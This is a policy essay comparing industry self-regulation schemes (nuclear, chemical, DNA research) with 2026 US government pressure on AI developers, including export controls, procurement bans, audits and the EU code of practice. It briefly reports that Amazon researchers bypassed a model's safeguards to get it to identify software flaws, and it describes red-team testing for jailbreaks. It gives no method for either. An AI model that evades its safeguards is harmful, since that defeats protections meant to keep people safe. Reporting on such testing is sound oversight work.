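In 1974 leading biologists publicly asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Nobody knew whether an altered bacterium could escape and spread disease. Scientists debated the risks at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976.

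The guidelines banned a few experiments and sorted the rest by suspected danger. Riskier work required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab. A biosafety committee at each institution oversaw the research there, and a national committee advised the NIH on difficult cases.

Universities had to comply or risk losing their NIH grants. After Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval, the NIH withdrew some of his funding.

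Private companies without NIH grants had no such duty, yet the leading ones followed the guidelines. The drug company Eli Lilly, for example, sought permission to grow insulin-producing bacteria in larger volumes than the guidelines normally allowed. Companies had good reason to cooperate. In 1977, Congress was considering several bills that would have extended the rules to industry. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city that year, and other towns could have added different rules. If something had gone wrong, a court might have treated a departure from the guidelines as negligence. The young companies also relied on university scientists, who would not want to be associated with reckless work.

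Cooperation also became easier. In 1980 the NIH added a procedure that protected companies' trade secrets. As experiments produced no sign of the feared epidemics, it repeatedly relaxed the guidelines and eventually exempted most routine work. This makes the case weaker evidence for voluntary compliance, because companies were never asked to follow strict rules for long. The NIH also did not routinely inspect private laboratories, so outsiders mostly had to take the companies' word that they were complying.

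### What separates the cases?

| Scheme | Cost of breaking the rules | Who checks | Effect of one member's failure on others | Authority in reserve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Care before certification | Expulsion in theory, though nobody had been expelled by 2000 | The company itself | Damage to the whole industry's reputation | The EPA, which did not enforce the codes |
| INPO | Shame before peers, dearer insurance, possible suspension | Teams with staff from rival utilities | Possible ruin | The NRC, which can close a plant |
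| Aviation reporting | No immunity for those who stay silent | NASA reads reports but does not inspect | Some loss of public confidence in flying | The FAA, which can suspend a licence |
| DNA guidelines | Loss of grants, but no direct penalty for companies | Mainly local biosafety committees | Public alarm and stricter laws | The NIH for grant holders, Congress for companies |

An industry's shared reputation can lead companies to start a voluntary scheme, but it does not ensure that the scheme works. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. The chemical and nuclear industries both fit that description, but their results were very different. One reason, according to King and Lenox, is that a chemical company that pollutes may lose only its reputation, whereas a fishing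 community that overfishes loses its fish. A trade association can protect the chemical company's reputation with advertising instead of cleaner plants.

INPO differs from Responsible Care much more clearly in its inspections and penalties. Tuck School of Business likewise lists impartial checks and pressure from regulators or campaigners among the features of effective programmes. The certification study suggests that what inspectors look at also matters. INPO's teams watched people run a plant, while Responsible Care's auditors certified that a company had a management system.

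*Changing Business as Usual* describes two failures that show the danger of a voluntary scheme with no regulator behind it. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated their exposure to falling house prices. Electric utilities also promised to manage toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan, and the EPA held off regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants that INPO inspected. The same company could thus be scrutinised closely for one hazard and very little for another, although the public never feared coal ash as much as reactors.

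In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep a promise to police themselves, using data on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some facilities had committed to self-policing by reporting their own violations to the EPA under a policy that reduces penalties for companies that do so. These facilities were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record.

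The finding about threats suggests that more pressure does not always produce more safety. Regular inspection seems to support a company's own commitment, but a direct threat may lead it to promise whatever will end the threat. Self-policing also worked worst at the facilities that most needed to improve, so a regulator can use it to save effort on careful companies but still has to inspect the others.

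### How far do these lessons apply to AI?

INPO's success is weak evidence for replacing AI regulation with voluntary oversight, because INPO never replaced nuclear regulation. Its members need a licence to run a plant, and the NRC inspects those plants too. INPO asks operators to do better than the law requires. AI companies in the United States face no comparable set of federal requirements.

The nuclear and chemical industries also understood their hazards better than AI companies understand theirs. Nuclear engineers knew what a meltdown was and could count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation. Chemical companies knew which substances were poisonous. AI evaluators do not yet have a standard way to test how safely an agent acts, so a peer inspector would have much less to measure. Genetic engineering in 1976 is closer to AI in this respect. The NIH began with strict rules and relaxed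 them as evidence accumulated. But the evidence was reassuring, and the organisms did not become more capable every few months, as AI models do.

Peer inspection would also be harder to arrange among AI developers. In INPO's early decades most utilities had local monopolies, so an engineer on loan from another utility was not a commercial threat. OpenAI would have much more to lose by letting an Anthropic engineer spend two weeks examining how it trains and monitors its models. Permanent inspectors from a neutral body could do the work, if companies paid enough to attract people with the necessary skills. AI developers could also copy INPO's link to insurance, but an insurer would need some way to estimate the chance of a serious accident.

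No accident has united AI developers the way Three Mile Island united the nuclear industry. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face may have helped bring the Accord's six signatories together, but Microsoft stayed out, whereas every nuclear operator joined INPO. The attack killed no one and did not make customers abandon AI, so a rival could still treat it mainly as OpenAI's problem.

A disaster would not necessarily improve oversight. After the Bhopal gas leak killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry set up a programme that let companies assess their own performance.

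## Is cooperation still voluntary when the government can punish refusal?

No American law gives an agency the power to shut down an AI model the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. But the Commerce Department got much the same result with export controls in June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order that made the review of frontier models voluntary.

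### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the less restricted version, only to a small number of organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American government, UK AISI, private groups and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

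On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic, which is a notice that a particular company needs an export licence for a named item. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

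The government did not publish the letter, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives its legal grounds, which include an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the administration complained that Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

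Anthropic disputed the danger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), saying that several less capable models, including ones from OpenAI and Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws. Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. The company argued that if the government recalled every product with one narrow weakness, almost no developer could release a new model. It also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

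Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, and the government has published no evaluation of its own. But officials had some reason to be cautious. Fable 5 differed only in its safeguards from a model that Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Three days after the launch, nobody could be sure the next bypass would be as minor as this one.

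Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control office, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications but need not approve is-informed letters. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessing models was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer is hard to reconcile with Transformer's report that CAISI's test had little influence on the decision. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers consider both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong.

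On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the order, allowing Anthropic's foreign employees and organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had made several concessions by then. It had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. It had promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It had also agreed to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation. But according to DW, Lutnick wrote in his letter that he lifted the restrictions after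 Anthropic agreed to terms such as proactively detecting security risks. So Anthropic negotiated at least some of these commitments while the government was keeping the company's best product off the market.

### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Fable was still offline. The White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser asked the company to give the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

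OpenAI complied on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos. Altman called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to the process, saying it did not want such access controls to become the long-term default because they keep the best tools from customers and cyber defenders. It said it was cooperating because it thought this was the best way to get a broad release within weeks. OpenAI judged that the model had not reached the Critical level of hacking ability.

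On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light" to a wider launch, and OpenAI released the model broadly two days later, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. The restriction had lasted 13 days.

OpenAI could lawfully have refused, so by the usual definition its cooperation was voluntary. But it had just seen the government force a rival to withdraw a product. OpenAI may also have wanted a phased release, since it said in its announcement that uncertainty about the model's abilities justified one. That cannot fully explain its decision, because it had planned to launch openly until the government asked it not to.

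### The powers in reserve

The government has several ways to make refusal expensive, and it wrote none of them for the safety testing of AI models.

Export control law is the government's fastest tool. Commerce has long used is-informed letters to stop American companies from sending chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national in the world. Mayer Brown finds the legal theory new as well, because Commerce had previously tried to control a model's weights but never the model itself. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions that remote access to cloud software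 is not one. Congress is considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think BIS does not have it yet.

A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the usual judicial review of agency action, so challengers must rely on narrower arguments like this one. Commerce can also use a legally doubtful power for 18 days and withdraw the order before a court is likely to rule.

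The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put national-defence orders first. On 24 February the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, warned Anthropic that he might use it to make the company supply its Claude models without restrictions, but he did not carry out the threat. The Act is better suited to obtaining a model for government use than to delaying its release.

Procurement is the simplest power, because the government can choose what it buys. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Losing a contract of that size would hurt a leading developer but not ruin it. But on 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

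Later that day Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to military work. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about working with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The threat to make other companies stop buying from Anthropic was therefore much more serious than the loss of the Pentagon's business.

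### Where does the Pentagon case stand?

The dispute concerned how the military could use Claude. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused the day before the deadline.

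The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation on 26 March, along with the president's order and Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing before imposing the penalties.

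Lin pointed out that the government's actions did not fit its claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic could not reach or alter a model once the military had it. The day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". MeriTalk notes that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

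The government won in Washington, where a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted 2–1 on 25 September to uphold the second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The statute behind the first designation concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. This one also covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" a system, which the majority read to include arranging or controlling how a product works. The majority therefore asked "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble and said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the first designation.

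Defence contractors therefore still cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, although other agencies can buy it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that this reading could let the government use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018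 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

Neither case directly concerns pre-release testing, but developers deciding whether to refuse a White House request can see what happened to one that refused the Pentagon. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued in June that the fight had served as a warning to the whole industry.

### Do requests work as orders?

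People who disagree about much else in AI policy have concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. Adam Conner makes this argument for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who worked on the administration's AI Action Plan, makes it from the right. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

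1. Officials can impose heavy costs on a developer whenever they choose.
2. Developers know this.
3. No published standard tells a developer how to avoid those costs.
4. A developer therefore has to treat an official request as an order.

The June letter is good evidence for the first step because it took effect immediately, without a hearing or another department's agreement. Courts can limit such powers, but the harm begins before they rule. Lin issued a temporary order a month after the president's announcement and her final ruling six months after it.

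A congressman asked Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, whether the government could make the next frontier developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in the June executive order. The order says that it creates no mandatory licence, but Kessler had now named a possible penalty for staying out.

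The third step was strongest in June. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. The government finished its review framework in August, so the few companies that officials briefed now know more, but everyone else still has to guess. An ordinary licensing system would at least give applicants written criteria and usually a way to appeal.

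OpenAI's restricted launch supports the conclusion, but later events show that companies do not always treat government requests as orders. Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their cryptography research when the NSA asked for one, and Microsoft suffered no obvious penalty for staying out of the Accord. "De facto licensing" therefore describes the release of models with exceptional hacking ability better than it describes American AI policy as a whole.

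Large developers may also have their own reasons to accept the arrangement. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that leading firms can gain more by influencing officials' decisions than they would under a comprehensive law. They help choose which partners get early access and help write rules that smaller rivals will have to follow. On this view, OpenAI was making a bargain as well as giving in to pressure. That could explain why a company would complain but still cooperate. The bargain does not help a small competitor, which faces the same penalties and has much less influence in the White House.

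### The case for making threats

A defender of the administration could accept most of this argument and still approve of the result. Both the economic models and INPO's record suggest that voluntary agreements work better with a strong threat behind them. Without one, a developer might ignore the review and release a dangerous model to get ahead of its rivals.

In *Agency Threats* (2011), the law professor Tim Wu gave the best-known defence of informal pressure, in which regulators warn an industry through letters, speeches and guidance instead of passing rules or bringing cases. He argued that this can be wise when a technology is new and the facts keep changing. A formal rule may lock in an early mistake, while doing nothing leaves the public exposed. A warning can influence companies immediately, and officials can revise it as they learn. Wu found informal pressure much harder to justify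 in a mature industry that regulators understand well.

Frontier AI fits his description of an uncertain industry. In June, Commerce was dealing with a model whose hacking ability had few precedents, and the government had not yet built the classified test that the executive order called for.

But Wu defended threats that let companies change their behaviour before anything happens to them, whereas the Anthropic letter was both the company's first formal notice and the penalty itself. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously, so officials may have warned it privately, but no public rule specified how quickly a developer had to deal with a reported weakness or how serious the weakness had to be. Wu's argument also justifies informality only while the uncertainty lasts, and by August the government had a framework it considered final but still kept private.

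As in the bargaining model, a threat encourages cooperation only if cooperating makes the penalty less likely. Anthropic had let government testers attack Fable's safeguards before launch and still had to take the model down. Another developer might conclude that allowing such testing offers little protection.

Short and Toffel found that American factories were less likely to keep promises made under an explicit threat, which is another reason for caution. AI companies may differ, but a government that relies on fear should check whether they keep their agreements.

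### What the law says about informal coercion

The Supreme Court has limited informal threats mainly in cases about speech. In the 1950s, a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors about publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban books, but its letters reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution and thanked them for their cooperation. Police officers visited to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the books named in the letters. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship because people do not lightly ignore a public officer's thinly veiled threats.

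The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. She had allegedly told one insurer that she would be less interested in pursuing its violations unrelated to the NRA if it cooperated. The justices unanimously let the case proceed. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use their power over third parties to punish or suppress the group's speech.

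Hegseth's ban worked similarly, by ordering defence contractors to cut off Anthropic. The government argued that the dispute was about a contract, not speech. Lin rejected this, citing *Vullo*. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the penalties would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the penalties. The government then had to prove that it would have imposed them even without the speech. It failed, partly because Hegseth had publicly tied the punishment to the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Civil-liberties groups and the libertarian Cato Institute supported Anthropic in the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

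The June letter would be much harder to challenge in this way. Some observers suspected that Commerce singled out Anthropic because of its feud with the Pentagon. Allies of the administration denied it, and no official is known to have linked the export controls to anything Anthropic had said. The government could also point out that it restricted an OpenAI model two weeks later.

OpenAI's case is even less like *Bantam Books*. Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech, and a company that delays a launch because its model is good at hacking would struggle to argue that the delay is censorship. It would have a much stronger claim if officials refused to allow the release unless the model gave different answers about politics. Conner thinks it is easy to imagine the administration secretly making such demands.

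A company that complies rarely sues. In *Bantam Books*, publishers brought the case after a distributor had given in. In *Vullo*, the suit came from the NRA, not from the insurers. When a developer quietly agrees to delay a model, its customers might have reason to complain, but they may never learn that officials asked for the delay.

### Which threats support cooperation?

A threat is more likely to support cooperation if a company can predict what will trigger it, an independent party can review it, and it applies equally to the company's rivals. The table compares the government's actions with the NRC's power over nuclear plants.

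| Use of power | Predictable? | Reviewable? | Applied alike? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closing a nuclear plant | Mostly, from published rules and licence terms | Yes | Yes, every operator needs a licence |
| Export controls on Fable and Mythos | No published standard | Narrowly, and probably too late to matter | Only to Anthropic |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | No published standard | No formal decision to appeal | Only to OpenAI |
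| Supply chain designations | Three days' warning | Yes, but over many months | Only to Anthropic |

Unequal treatment is the hardest of these faults to judge. If Anthropic's tests were right, a rule against models that could find the flaws described in Amazon's report would have covered several competitors too. The government made a request to OpenAI before its launch but gave Anthropic an order after its launch. Favouritism could explain the difference, but so could timing, since officials can ask for a delay only before a model is released. A public rule with stated reasons would help outsiders tell which explanation is right. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

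Some improvements would need no new statute. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control for models above a stated technical threshold, using an existing category for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know what worried the government. Just Security proposes public guidance on the threat Commerce saw, how a company can address it, and whether other models are likely to face the same restrictions. Either step would give companies a better idea of how to avoid the penalty but would not make it less severe.

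Kessler expects the government to write more rules on frontier releases, but he said at the same hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

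## Can law support cooperation without requiring a licence?

A legislature can make cooperation more reliable without giving officials control over releases. It can punish a company for lying about its promises, protect one that accepts outside audits, or give the testing agency duties and funding that a president cannot easily take away. Such laws become formal regulation when the government can penalise a company for declining to take part, even if no licence is required.

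### Holding companies to their own promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers, including companies that claim to follow a voluntary code but don't. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* cites the agency's many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two former programmes for moving Europeans' data to the United States. The FTC has also warned companies selling access to AI models that they must keep their commitments to customers wherever they made them, according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

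Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer of Heron, advertises that an independent auditor checks every model before launch, and then launches Heron without an audit. The FTC would have to prove three things:

1. Larkfield made the claim, either openly or by implication.
2. The claim was likely to mislead customers who were acting reasonably.
3. The claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect a customer's decision to buy or use the product.

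The agency would not have to prove that Larkfield meant to deceive anyone. A hospital might well choose Heron because of the audit, so this would be a fairly easy case.

Most real pledges would be harder to enforce. The Accord's noncommittal wording would give the FTC little basis for a case, though the December promise to hire an external auditor is a clear enough claim. A promise made privately to CAISI might not be enforceable at all, because customers never saw it. A company that openly withdraws a promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its training pledge in February 2026, has not misled anyone who becomes a customer afterwards.

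The penalty for a first offence is also weak. The FTC usually can't fine a company the first time it deceives customers. It can get an order against the company and seek fines if the company breaks it.

Current FTC leaders accept the legal theory but have other priorities. Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims* reports that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has called comprehensive AI regulation at this stage "foolish" and prefers to enforce existing laws. The policy on AI and deception that the agency proposed in 2026 concerns companies that secretly steer a model's answers away from what users expect. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* notes that this includes changes made to comply with state AI laws. The power that could enforce a safety pledge may therefore weaken state regulation. The International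 Center for Law & Economics complains that the proposal gives companies little idea of which practices the FTC would consider illegal.

Securities law protects investors in a similar way. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company all have publicly traded shares. An investor who sues over a broken safety promise generally has to prove that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money when the truth came out. The Securities and Exchange Commission can bring its own case without proving reliance or loss.

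Investors have recovered money over companies' safety statements before. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Shareholders sued over the company's statements about its safety record and settled for $265 million. The money compensated them for the fall in the share price, and they could sue only after the disaster. Courts also tend to dismiss legal claims based on vague statements, such as that a company takes safety seriously, because no sensible investor would rely on them.

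The most serious objection to enforcing promises is that companies will make fewer of them. A lawyer who has read the Safe Harbor cases will advise a developer to "aim" for an audit instead of promising one. Legislators can respond by making the promise compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million when they break it. Each company writes its own framework and needs no approval to release a model. But SB 53 is formal regulation, because a company can no longer avoid the risk of penalties by making no promises. The FTC, by contrast, enforces only promises that a company chose to make.

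### Legal protection in exchange for an audit

Lawmakers can also make promises more attractive by offering developers protection from lawsuits. Someone harmed by a criminal's use of an AI model may sue the developer for negligence, so this protection would be valuable. In 2025 Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, proposed a plan for private governance in which the government would license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Joining would be optional, but certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. If the government found that a certifier had done its job badly, it could revoke the licence, and the developers relying on that certifier would lose their protection, which gives them a reason to choose a careful one.

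California's SB 813 began as a version of this idea. Under the text introduced in 2025, certification would have created a legal presumption that might protect developers in civil cases, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. By January 2026, legislators had added a state commission on AI standards to the bill. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names the nonprofit Fathom as the bill's source.

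The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September sets criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", and a companion law, AB 1405, requires other AI auditors to register with the state. No company has to get an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that an audit can help reduce a company's liability under one of the laws, which is a much smaller reward than the presumption in the original bill.

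Critics of a safe harbour object that it protects companies before auditors have proved themselves. Nobody yet knows how well an audit of a frontier model predicts whether the model will cause harm. The chemical industry's certificates made no detectable difference to emissions, so the concern is reasonable. A victim could lose the right to sue because of a certificate from an organisation with no track record. Competition between certifiers could make this worse, since a developer could hire the least demanding one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they were paid by the banks whose products they rated.

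Fathom responds that competition lets verifiers improve their methods, and that the government can revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". This should improve verifiers over time, but a failure in the field may be the accident that the audit was supposed to prevent. Revoking the licence afterwards does not restore the victim's claim unless the law also removes the developer's protection from liability for past harm.

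A better response is to increase audited companies' legal protection gradually. At first, a law could protect them only from punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as punishment. Victims would still be paid for their losses. Legislators could extend the protection once they can compare audit results with later incidents.

California has in effect taken the cautious route by regulating auditors first. Under AB 1405, an auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. Registration becomes compulsory in January 2029, though Newsom has since ordered officials to meet some deadlines about a year early. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both auditing bills because national and international standards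 were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported them. The trade group has a point about duplication, but waiting for a settled standard would leave companies to choose auditors this winter without any rules on independence.

An audit scheme becomes formal regulation once a company must buy an audit, as in Illinois, the first state to require annual independent safety audits of frontier developers (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). Newsom's order also raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies, which would be formal regulation too if California made it compulsory.

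### Contracts and relief from state law

Governments can reward cooperation when they buy things. Since 2014, Britain has required suppliers on some government contracts to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, which shows that a company takes basic precautions against hacking. The certificate is optional for other companies. An American agency could similarly prefer models that CAISI has tested.

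Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from defence contractors shows how a government can abuse its power as a buyer. A fair procurement rule would use published criteria, apply to every bidder, and affect only what the government buys. A rule that also restricts sales between private companies works more like a ban.

Relief from state law could be worth more to a developer than a government contract, because a company that releases a model nationwide may have to follow several states' rules. California's SB 53 contains a small example of such relief. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The office may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the federal standard is intended to address catastrophic risk and its reporting requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. Once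 a developer tells the office it will use the federal standard, meeting that standard counts as complying with the California rule, and failing to meet it violates California law.

Guidance documents are the most interesting item on that list because they are not normally binding. A federal agency such as CAISI could write reporting guidance without new powers from Congress. If California accepted that guidance, it would become enforceable against developers that chose to follow it, and other developers could keep reporting to California.

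The drawback is that the federal standard does not have to require reports to California, so state officials might never hear about an incident that a federal agency preferred to keep quiet. In 2026, federal officials told CAISI to pause its public reports. California can withdraw its acceptance if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions, but that protects it only against a change in the rules. It would be safer to accept only a standard that gives the state a copy of each report.

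Several proposals in Congress would instead block state laws for every developer. Companies would get this exemption whether or not they cooperated, so by itself it gives them no reason to join a voluntary scheme.

### Japan's duty without a penalty

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, requires companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures, but sets no fine for refusing. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights, then give the companies involved guidance and advice. Officials have said they may publicly name a company in serious cases.

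Japan's government has so far pressured foreign companies mainly through requests. In October 2025, after users of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 made clips resembling Japanese cartoon characters, officials asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright, and the digital minister mentioned the Act as a possible next step. In January 2026 the minister responsible for AI, Kimi Onoda, said the government had asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people. She said officials would consider legal measures if X did not improve the service.

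X restricted Grok's image editing that month, but it would probably have done so without Japan's letter. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation that could end in a large fine. Neither case involved testing a frontier model before release.

The obvious objection is that a foreign developer can ignore a duty that carries no penalty. Defenders of the Japanese approach can reply that a company with many Japanese customers has a reputation to protect there, and that an investigation turns a vague complaint into published facts. Pressure on a company's reputation should work best for harms the public can see. Customers noticed what Grok was producing, but they would not know if a developer had given officials an incomplete account of its safety tests.

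House Democratic committee leaders are now trying something similar in the United States. They have asked five frontier companies to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* The companies can decline for now, but Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas when they take control of the House committees in January, and a witness who defies one can be prosecuted. Japan's duty would likewise become formal regulation if its parliament added a fine for refusing to answer investigators.

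### The European Union's code of practice

In the European Union, the duties are already binding, but companies can choose how to show that they have met them. The AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns the Act's duties into specific steps. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most powerful models.

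A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, has promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A developer that refuses to sign has to show by other means that it complies, and it can expect more requests for information. But the Commission can still act against a signatory that breaks the law.

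OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Yet Meta signed the White House Accord a year later. One plausible explanation is that the Accord carries no penalties, whereas a European regulator could have held Meta to the code if it had signed.

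Meta's complaint is also the best argument against this design. If regulators treat the code as the normal way to comply, its drafters can add duties that no parliament voted for, and companies will feel unable to refuse. However, Meta did refuse and could still sell its models in Europe. It was free to use a different method of compliance but had to justify that method.

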